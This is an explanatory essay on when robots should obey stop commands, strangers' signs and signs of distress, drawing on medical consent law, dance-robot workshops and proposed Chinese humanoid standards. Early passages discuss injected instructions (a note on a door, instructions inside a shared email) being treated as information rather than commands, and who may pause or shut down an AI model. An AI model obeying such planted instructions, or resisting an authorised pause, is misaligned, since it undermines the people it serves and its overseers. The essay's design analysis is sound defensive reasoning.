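A robot's camera will pick up many instructions from people who have no authority over it. For example, someone may tape a note reading "Robots: leave all parcels here" to a door. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a rule for similar cases in text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the 2024 version, which required the model to treat instructions inside quoted text, images, files and tool outputs as information. Anthropic gives the example of a user sharing an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but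 it should take their presence into account when deciding what its principals would want.

A note on a door telling a delivery robot to leave parcels there is evidence that somebody wants them there. If the building's manager wrote it, the people who sent the robot may well want it to comply, but a thief could have written the same words. The robot can ask its operator or try to reach the recipient before leaving a parcel.

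A robot can treat a sign as information and still give it considerable weight. It should go around a "Wet floor" sign without checking who put it there, because its operator would want it to avoid slipping and a false sign would cause only a short detour. Road signs are different because traffic law gives them authority, so a driverless car must obey them. That authority doesn't extend to a speed limit that someone has painted on a sign without permission.

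A stranger who beckons to a delivery robot is also giving it information. They may want to ask for directions or warn it about a hole in the pavement. The robot could therefore slow down and listen, but it should not follow them.

A stranger's raised palm needs a different rule. Anthropic wants Claude to be less wary of unverified instructions that ask for more caution. For example, if a message falsely claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would follow the same request from a user. This guidance is close to the engineers' distinction between stopping and starting, but it doesn't quite cover the raised palm, because the stranger is not a user either.

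Anthropic also asks Claude to comply when Anthropic itself genuinely wants to pause it, partly because doing nothing is rarely harmful. That assumption is reasonable for a program editing a document, but not for a robot lifting someone. So robot makers can't simply adopt the AI companies' rankings and need their own rule that anyone may stop the robot. That rule belongs in the separate stop detector, so that the robot can stop without a model first checking the stranger's rank.

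### Anyone, or only an authorised person?

Some people want stopping to depend on authority too. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, The Next Web). He wants "an authorized person" to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and wants the controls on what it can do to sit outside the model.

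This is a sensible rule for a company's software. A stranger on the internet usually has no reason to stop a hospital's records system, and a stop control open to everyone would be an easy way to attack it. But a robot arm can injure people who have no account, badge or contract with its owner. Nadella's principle requires that an authorised person be able to stop the model, but it does not prohibit others from stopping it, so a robot maker could adopt the principle and still let bystanders stop the machine.

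A robot that obeyed only authorised stops would have to identify the person first. Suppose its recogniser misses 1 in 100 shouts of "stop" from the authorised user, and its voice check wrongly rejects 1 in 10 of the rest. About 11 in every 100 of that user's shouts would then fail. The failure rate could be higher in an emergency, since shouting makes speakers harder to identify. The check would also reject every stop from a visitor.

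If anyone can stop a robot, some people will do it for fun or out of hostility. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) describes children who blocked a robot's path in a Japanese shopping centre and sometimes hit or kicked it. The researchers programmed the robot to predict when this was likely and move towards adults. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A person could also stop a car to trap the passenger inside, which is worse than a delay.

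However, taking away people's right to stop robots would not have prevented most of this. The children were standing in the way, and a robot must not drive into a child, however the child behaves. Designers can change what the robot does after it stops. Suppose children stop a delivery robot 20 times a day. If it waits ten minutes each time for staff to arrive, it loses 200 minutes a day. If it waits 15 seconds, checks that its path is clear and carries on, it loses five minutes.

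A short wait is suitable only where restarting creates no hazard, which is also when the Machinery Regulation lets a machine restart by itself. The robot couldn't rely on a short wait while gripping somebody's arm, or after anyone had pressed the emergency stop button. If a passenger is trapped, the car should keep its doors locked, let the passenger call for help, and then drive away once it can do so without hitting anybody.

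Anyone should therefore be able to interrupt a robot, but only someone with authority should be able to keep it out of service for the rest of the day. If a passer-by stops a delivery robot because its wheel is smoking, the robot or its remote staff should check the wheel before it moves again, but the passer-by should not decide when it returns to work. Nadella's principle fits the longer kind of stop well.

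### When the patient, the child and the carer disagree

The distinction between interrupting a robot and keeping it stopped also helps when several people are entitled to give it commands. Suppose a woman is doing her stretches and her daughter, who looks after her, thinks she has done enough. The woman says "keep going" and the daughter says "stop".

The robot should stop, because the daughter may have seen something her mother hasn't, such as a sleeve caught in the robot's elbow. It can then ask what is wrong. If the daughter only thinks eight lifts are plenty, her mother can tell the robot to continue, since it is her arm and her exercise. If the daughter's finger is trapped, the mother can't restart the robot, because its next movement would affect someone else's body. The robot should wait until the finger is free.

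If instead the mother says "stop" and the daughter tells the robot to finish the set, the robot stops and does not resume. The daughter may be right that the exercise would help, and she can try to persuade her mother, but neither she nor the physiotherapist has the authority to overrule an adult who understands the stretch and has refused it. Even if the mother could not understand the exercise, pulling her arm away should stop the robot.

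Briggs and Scheutz's example rules would not settle the dispute if both women were supervisors. Each woman's wish could oblige the robot to do what she wanted, and it could refuse only because of danger. Designers could make the robot obey whoever spoke last, but it is better to decide beforehand whose body or task each order concerns.

Children complicate this because their parents make many decisions for them. Suppose an eight-year-old is exercising a stiff elbow after a fracture. She says "stop" after four bends, but her father says the doctor ordered ten. The robot should stop at once and could offer a smaller bend or a rest. Her father can normally agree to treatment on her behalf, but that does not entitle him to have a machine bend her arm while she resists. If the treatment can't wait, a clinician in the room should decide, as with an urgent wash. A child alone in a driverless car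 on a motorway is still an exception, but the car can leave at the next exit and connect her to an adult.

Her four-year-old brother may discover that shouting "stop" freezes the robot and make a game of it. The robot should not learn to ignore him, since he may one day shout because its cable has caught around her neck. He should not be able to start the robot, but his sister or father can restart it after each interruption. If the game goes on, their father can take him out of the room.

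An adult who interrupts on purpose is harder to remove. If the daughter says "stop" every time her mother restarts the exercise, her right to interrupt becomes a veto. The mother could arrange with the physiotherapist that her daughter's spoken stops cause only a brief hold with the arm supported, and then the mother decides whether to continue. The emergency stop button should still work for the daughter as it does for everyone else. If she keeps pressing it just to get her way, somebody will have to talk to her, because if the robot disabled the button, it wouldn't work when she had a good reason to press it.

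## When words and body disagree

When a mother and daughter disagree about a stretch, the robot can follow the one whose arm is being stretched. That rule doesn't help when one person's words and body conflict. If the person being stretched says "keep going" and then winces, both signals come from someone with the right to direct the stretch.

One view is that the body should win. The argument for it has four premises:

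1. People can withdraw their consent at any time.
2. They can withdraw it without words.
3. Distress is good evidence that they have withdrawn it.
4. A needless pause costs little.

Therefore, the robot should stop when a person shows distress, even if they have said "keep going".

### Does distress withdraw consent?

The first premise is standard in medicine. The UK Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent* (2009) advised clinicians that patients who are capable of making the decision can withdraw consent at any time, including partway through a procedure. If stopping would put the patient's life at risk, the clinician may be entitled to continue until the risk is over. This exception only delays the stop, so it does not make consent irrevocable once a procedure has begun. If a patient under local anaesthetic tells a surgeon to stop, the surgeon may still have to close the wound,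 but should not go on with the operation.

The guide also accepts consent without words, for example when a patient who understands what is about to happen holds out an arm for a blood pressure test. If holding out an arm can give consent, pulling it back can presumably withdraw it. A wince is different because it is involuntary. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is an act or a state of mind. If it is an act, a wince can't withdraw consent and shows at most that the person might want to withdraw it. The person may already have stopped consenting before they winced if consent is a state of mind. On either view the wince is only evidence, so the argument depends on the third premise.

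A wince doesn't always mean the person wants to stop. The guide warns that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and that the patient may be willing to continue with reassurance. If ten of 100 winces during a course of stretches came from someone who wanted to stop, a robot that stopped the exercise at every wince would act against the person's wishes 90 times.

Defenders can reply that one chance in ten is enough to justify asking, and that the instruction is out of date because the person said "keep going" before the arm passed shoulder height. According to the guide, clinicians may need to seek consent again if a patient's condition has changed significantly, and pain, panic and shock can reduce a person's capacity to consent. A robot therefore shouldn't assume that someone who winces in silence is content.

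The fourth premise is true of one pause but not of many. If someone winces on each of 30 lifts and the robot pauses for 20 seconds every time, the session lasts ten minutes longer. Answering "Does that hurt?" thirty times is also tiresome, and a pause at the most painful height may hurt more than finishing the lift. The robot can avoid most of this by applying an answer to later lifts as well. Someone who says "keep going" with their arm at the height where it hurts has made a decision about that pain. The robot needs to ask again only if the distress gets worse, looks different or comes with a new movement.

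Even then, the conclusion is too broad. "The robot should stop" could mean ending the exercise, but the fourth premise is only about pausing. Ending the exercise may deprive the person of a useful stretch, and nothing in the argument shows that this loss is small. The premises support only pausing and asking. Once the person answers, the answer takes priority over both the earlier instruction and the wince.

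### Four difficult cases

In painful physiotherapy, a grimace is usually poor evidence that the patient wants to stop. The robot can continue through a grimace that it ought to ask about in any other setting, as long as the pain stays below the limit the patient accepted beforehand. The patient can lower that limit at any time by saying so. Raising it should take longer, perhaps with the knee at rest and the therapist present, because a patient in the middle of a painful knee bend may agree to more pain just to get the session over.

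A patient who is frightened by a scan may want it to continue so that it ends sooner. Suppose a robot is holding an ultrasound probe against a man's abdomen, and he is shaking and says, "Please just get it done." He was already afraid when he said this, so his words take the fear into account, and a pause would prolong the scan that frightens him. The robot should continue, tell him how long is left, and stop if he says so or pushes the probe away. If he had said the same words in the waiting room and started shaking only when the probe touched him, the robot should ask once whether to continue.

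In Searle's terms, "I'm fine" describes how the person feels and doesn't direct the robot to do anything. Many people also say it to avoid causing trouble, so it is weak evidence of how they feel. A robot that has paused because someone winced should not take "I'm fine" as an instruction to resume. It could ask a question that makes every choice equally easy, such as "Shall I go on, go lower or leave it there?" If the person chooses to go on, the robot should do so without arguing about the look on their face. It can lift a little more slowly, since that is compatible with the instruction.

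A robot carrying someone may have nowhere safe to stop. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* advises doctors to stop a procedure "as soon as it is safe to do so" if a patient indicates they want it to end. It gives the same advice for patients who lack capacity and want to stop because of pain or discomfort.

Suppose a robot is moving a woman from her bed to a chair and she groans. It can hold her still for a moment and ask what she wants. If she doesn't answer, it should put her down as soon as it can without hurting her. If the chair is four seconds away and the bed twelve, it should continue to the chair, even though an onlooker might think it had ignored her. If she says "stop", the robot should not put her in the chair unless she then asks for it.

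### Dancers and emergency stop buttons

People who supervise robots also have to decide whether to act on signs of distress. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops at which professional dancers with disabilities improvised with robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each robot had a team member who watched closely, ready to press an emergency stop button.

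At the workshop in February 2024, the dancer guiding the first robot arm had her eyes closed. Her partner had begun taking what looked like risks, bending under the second arm and turning their back on it. As the partner crouched, the arm swung down and touched their back, and they ducked. The person in charge of that robot's button gave a distressed grin and tensed her shoulders. Her hand hovered over the button, but she didn't press it.

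She said afterwards that she had felt uncomfortable and nearly stopped the robot. But she thought the dancer was being deliberately provocative, and she trusted their skill. The dancer called the improvisation one of their nicest moments with the robot.

Only the operator was visibly distressed in this incident. A robot that stopped whenever anyone in the room looked alarmed would have ended a dance that both dancers found rewarding. The operator was entitled to press the button if she saw danger, but her tense shoulders were not evidence that the dancer wanted to stop.

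Another incident at the same workshop did end in an emergency stop. A dancer was leaning back on cushions, with their prostheses off, while the team tested a recorded movement, mistakenly playing it on the wrong robot. When the arm moved unexpectedly, the dancer drew both arms inwards and glanced at the person with the button. The person at the control software made a concerned noise and stood up. The arm then turned quickly towards the dancer's legs, and two seconds later, when it was close to their left thigh, the operator pressed the button. Benford and colleagues count about ten seconds of glances, movements and noises before the stop, during which nobody spoke.

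If the robot had slowed down when the dancer's arms came in, the team would have lost very little, since this was only a test. But the incident was not a conflict between words and body. The dancer had not started dancing, and later pointed out that someone sitting back and watching isn't choosing to take risks in the way a performer is. The incident is a good argument for using cues when there is no instruction, but not for letting them override one.

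The evidence is also selective. The team picked out 60 video clips, chose 13 for closer study and published the three that best illustrated its themes. The paper doesn't report how often people glanced at each other or gasped when nothing was wrong, so readers can't estimate how many false stops a robot would make if it reacted to such cues.

The team had agreed on ways to show readiness and to start and end an improvisation. With access to those signals, a robot could have told whether an improvisation was under way without reading any faces. It could then have tolerated a dancer crouching beneath its arm during the dance, but slowed down for a small defensive movement before the dance began.

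The workshops also offer some evidence that needless stops are disruptive. The arms locked whenever a dancer pushed them beyond preset limits, for example on speed or torque, which repeatedly cut improvisations short. The dancers wiggled the arms to find the limits, with little success, and had to settle for slower movements. Benford and colleagues suggest that robots should signal discomfort, for instance by resisting, before they freeze. The operators also lacked a gentler option, because their button cut the power. A control that slowed the arm might have suited the collision better.

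### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. A robot is being paternalistic if it stops a stretch because the person looks hurt, even though they have asked it to continue.

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that an officer may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If they know the bridge is risky, the decision to cross is normally theirs. A robot's first pause is like the officer's intervention, since it lets the person choose with the pain in mind. A fifth pause, after four clear answers about the same pain, is much harder to defend.

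Disabled people have particular reason to object, because others often treat their bodies as fragile. The workshop team tried to avoid this by treating the dancers as skilled professionals learning to use new equipment. During the dance that included the collision, the dancer seemed to wobble on their prostheses and then rested a forearm on the moving robot. Software trained on how people without prostheses balance might have taken the wobble for the start of a fall. A robot using that software would stop this dancer more often than others, and its makers would probably consider the extra stops a safety benefit.

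The operator who held back relied on knowing how this dancer liked to work. The team also discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should have the button, since each would notice different things. A robot that has just met someone has neither kind of knowledge about them, so it should ask early in the first session and rely on the answers as long as the movement and the distress stay the same.

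### Raised hands and safewords

Dentists often invite patients to raise a hand if they want a break. Patients can't easily speak with instruments in their mouths, and a dentist who expects some wincing needs another way to tell when a patient really wants to stop.

An agreed stop signal also makes a wince without the signal weaker evidence that the person wants to stop. Imagine that one wince in five comes from a dental patient who wants to stop. If nine in ten of those patients raise a hand, and nobody else does, only about 1 in 41 winces without a raised hand comes from someone who wants to stop. The dentist can reasonably carry on. If panic keeps half of the patients who want to stop from raising a hand, the figure rises to 1 in 9, and the dentist should be more careful.

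So the signal has to be one that the person can make at the worst moment, even with an arm in the robot's grip.

Knowing about the signal might also calm patients who never use it, but that is harder to establish than the gain in information. A fair test would give the signal to some patients at random, because those who ask for one are probably more nervous to begin with. The dentists would also have to honour it every time, because a dentist who responds to a raised hand with "nearly done" may leave the patient more frightened than if they had never agreed on a signal.

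People who act out resistance or pain in consensual sex often agree on a safeword, an unlikely word such as "pineapple" that ends the scene at once. The agreement makes that word a command and lets them say "no" and "stop" without ending the scene.

Robot designers can safely copy the practice of agreeing on an extra stop word, such as "pineapple", but weakening "stop" is more dangerous. A person in real trouble may forget "pineapple" and shout "stop" instead. A human partner may notice the change in tone, but current voice systems often fail to act on tone. A visitor won't know about the agreement. If a robot is holding somebody, "stop" should therefore still make it pause at least briefly, whatever the users have agreed. In a game where the robot can't hurt anyone, the players can agree that "stop" has no effect.

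When one partner can't speak, some couples agree that dropping a held object ends the scene. Like the enabling device, this also works if the person faints, because they will let go. A care robot could use a soft ball with a pressure sensor in the same way, though it would cause many false stops for someone with a weak grip.

### May a person tell a robot to ignore their distress?

Some people would like to tell the robot before the exercise, "Ignore me if I look upset." A man with a facial tic may be tired of answering questions about it. A woman who has panicked in earlier sessions may want help to get through this one.

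The usual precedent is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. His order made sense because he knew in advance that the song would mislead him. But a person about to try a new stretch doesn't know how much it will hurt. If they cry out, they may have learned something they didn't know when they gave the instruction, so the instruction shouldn't automatically take priority.

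English law gives more force to advance refusals than to advance consent. The *Reference guide to consent* explains that adults can refuse particular treatments ahead of time, and that clinicians must follow a valid refusal that applies to the situation as if the patient had just made it. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed. Advance consent doesn't bind the patient, who can withdraw it during the procedure if they have capacity. By analogy, a robot should treat "stop if I cry" as binding but let a person who said "carry on if I cry" change their mind.

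| Instruction given before the exercise | Should the robot accept it? |
| --- | --- |
| "Stop if I go quiet" | Yes |
| "Don't ask about my winces" | Yes, for that exercise and that session |
| "Carry on unless I raise my hand" | Only for winces and similar signs, and only if the person can reliably raise it |
| "Carry on even if I pull away" | No |
| "Carry on even if I say 'stop'" | No, though the person can agree that the word will cause only a brief hold |

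People who tell a robot to ignore their winces are correcting how it interprets their faces, much as someone might tell a new carer, "I always look cross." Pulling away is different because it is an action, and to carry on, the robot would have to use force against the effort they are making at that moment.

Even an acceptable instruction of this kind should not switch off the robot's limits on force. The instruction should also come from the person whose body is involved, not from a care home that wants shorter sessions.

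The guide lets clinicians continue in some cases where pain or panic has taken away a patient's capacity, if continuing is in the patient's best interests. But it warns them not to use this as an excuse to ignore distress. A robot shouldn't make that judgement by itself, so if someone who has asked it to ignore their distress seems too panicked to respond, it should pause and call a person.

### China's proposed confirmation rule

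China may soon require some robots to get a clear yes before they touch people. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. These are only proposals to write the standards, so the rules could still change a good deal.

One of the nine standards would cover ethics. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, write that intimate physical interaction would need the user's active confirmation (主动确认). Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, adds that users would have to confirm in advance. The standard is for humanoids that work closely with people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree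 and Agibot are helping to draft it.

If "active" means deliberate, a robot could not treat a smile or a relaxed posture as permission for a hug. That would match the machine safety principle that starting a hazardous movement takes a deliberate act. But the rule as reported leaves several practical questions open:

- *What is intimate?* The word clearly suggests a caress, but it might also cover washing someone or putting an arm around them to lift them out of bed.
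- *Who is the user?* In a care home it could be the resident or the nurse who operates the robot. Only the resident's confirmation would protect the resident.
- *How long does a confirmation last?* A box that someone ticked when the robot arrived is technically confirmation in advance, but it says little about what they want months later.

Neither report mentions what should happen if a person confirms and then stiffens or pulls away. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes separate guidelines, issued on 30 November by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which call for manual intervention so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operations when necessary. Under the two sets of rules, a person would confirm before intimate contact and somebody could intervene manually to end it. The standard should add that pulling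 away suspends the confirmation, since someone in a robot's arms may be unable to reach a control.

A strict rule would also stop robots from giving intimate care to people who can't actively confirm anything, such as those with advanced dementia. That may be the right result where a human carer is available. If the drafters want to allow such care, they will have to say who can authorise it and require the robot to respect any resistance.

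### A calm person who says "stop"

Words and body can also conflict the other way round. The person in the stretching exercise says "stop" in a level voice, with a relaxed face and a steady pulse, and the robot's sensors detect no pain or fear.

The robot should stop even if the person doesn't look upset, because the decision is about their own arm. Some people's faces move very little, and some go still when they are frightened. The person may also feel fine but have had enough.

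The rule for both kinds of conflict is

halt if S ∨ (D ∧ ¬A)

where ∨ means "or", S means that somebody has told the robot to stop, D that the robot has detected distress in the person it is handling, and A that this person has already decided to continue through distress of that kind and strength. After a halt caused by D alone, the robot asks what the person wants. Calmness does not appear in the formula, so no reading of a face or a pulse can cancel "stop".

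A drawback is that the robot also obeys slips of the tongue, but a person who said "stop" by mistake can correct themselves in a second or two. If the robot relied on the person's calm face instead, someone who meant "stop" would have to act distressed to make it let go of their arm.

### What it should take to resume

Once the robot has stopped, it needs a new instruction before it goes on. That instruction can be hard to judge, as the Canadian lawsuit *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* illustrates. *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination* (Bélanger-Hardy, 1993) describes the case of a 49-year-old Toronto hospital worker who had bleeding around her brain in December 1980. To find the source, doctors passed a catheter through her groin and injected dye into her arteries for X-rays.

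During the second of these tests, Ciarlariello began to moan and cry out. She breathed very fast and bent her legs. When she got her breath back, she told the doctors to stop the test, and they did, though they left part of the catheter inside her. About ten minutes later, one of them explained that only one artery remained and that it would take five minutes. Ciarlariello said they could continue. The last injection caused an extremely rare allergic reaction that left her almost completely paralysed.

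Three courts rejected the claim against the doctors, for different reasons. The trial judge held that the patient had suspended her consent and then freely renewed it. The Court of Appeal treated the decision to continue the procedure as a matter of medical judgement. The Supreme Court of Canada gave priority to her right to decide, and found that she had agreed to the final injection.

Bélanger-Hardy doubts that this agreement was voluntary. Ciarlariello was seriously ill, had just been through extreme anxiety, and was lying on an examination table surrounded by medical staff, with the catheter still in place. The injury doesn't show whether she agreed voluntarily, because a calm and willing patient could have had the same reaction.

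A week earlier, the doctor who later asked her about continuing had been more cautious. Ciarlariello had clearly agreed to the first test by signing a consent form, but she was drowsy from sedatives and seemed to understand little English, so the doctor had good reason to doubt her consent. The doctor destroyed the form and sent her back to her own hospital so that staff could consult her family.

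A robot can reduce this kind of pressure by changing the person's position before it asks about resuming. It should lower the person's arm to a comfortable height and let go if it can, so that the person isn't deciding while in its grip. It may then have to begin the stretch again. If it can't let go safely, it should give the person more time and offer to call someone.

The wording of the question matters too. Medical Protection advises doctors to explain the consequences of stopping "without implying coercion", and to let patients know that it won't compromise their care. "There are two lifts left, and we can leave them for today" gives the person the facts and makes it easy to stop. "Only two more!" is encouragement, which some people want from a physiotherapist, but it makes their answer less informative.

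| What halted the robot | What it needs before it resumes |
| --- | --- |
| The person's wince, with no command | An answer from them that they want to go on |
| The person's own "stop" | A new instruction from them that names the action, such as "lift it again" |
| A visitor's "stop" | A check for the danger the visitor noticed, then the person's agreement |
| The emergency stop button | The same check and agreement, after someone has released the button, and then a separate start command |

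After a spoken "stop", a sigh of relief or a murmured "okay" is not enough for the robot to resume. If the person says "lift it again" in a shaking voice, the robot can mention that they could rest first, and then do as they ask.

The robot should ask about resuming only once. If the person says no, they can still restart the exercise later by telling the robot to. If the robot repeated the question every minute, the person might eventually say yes just to make it stop asking.
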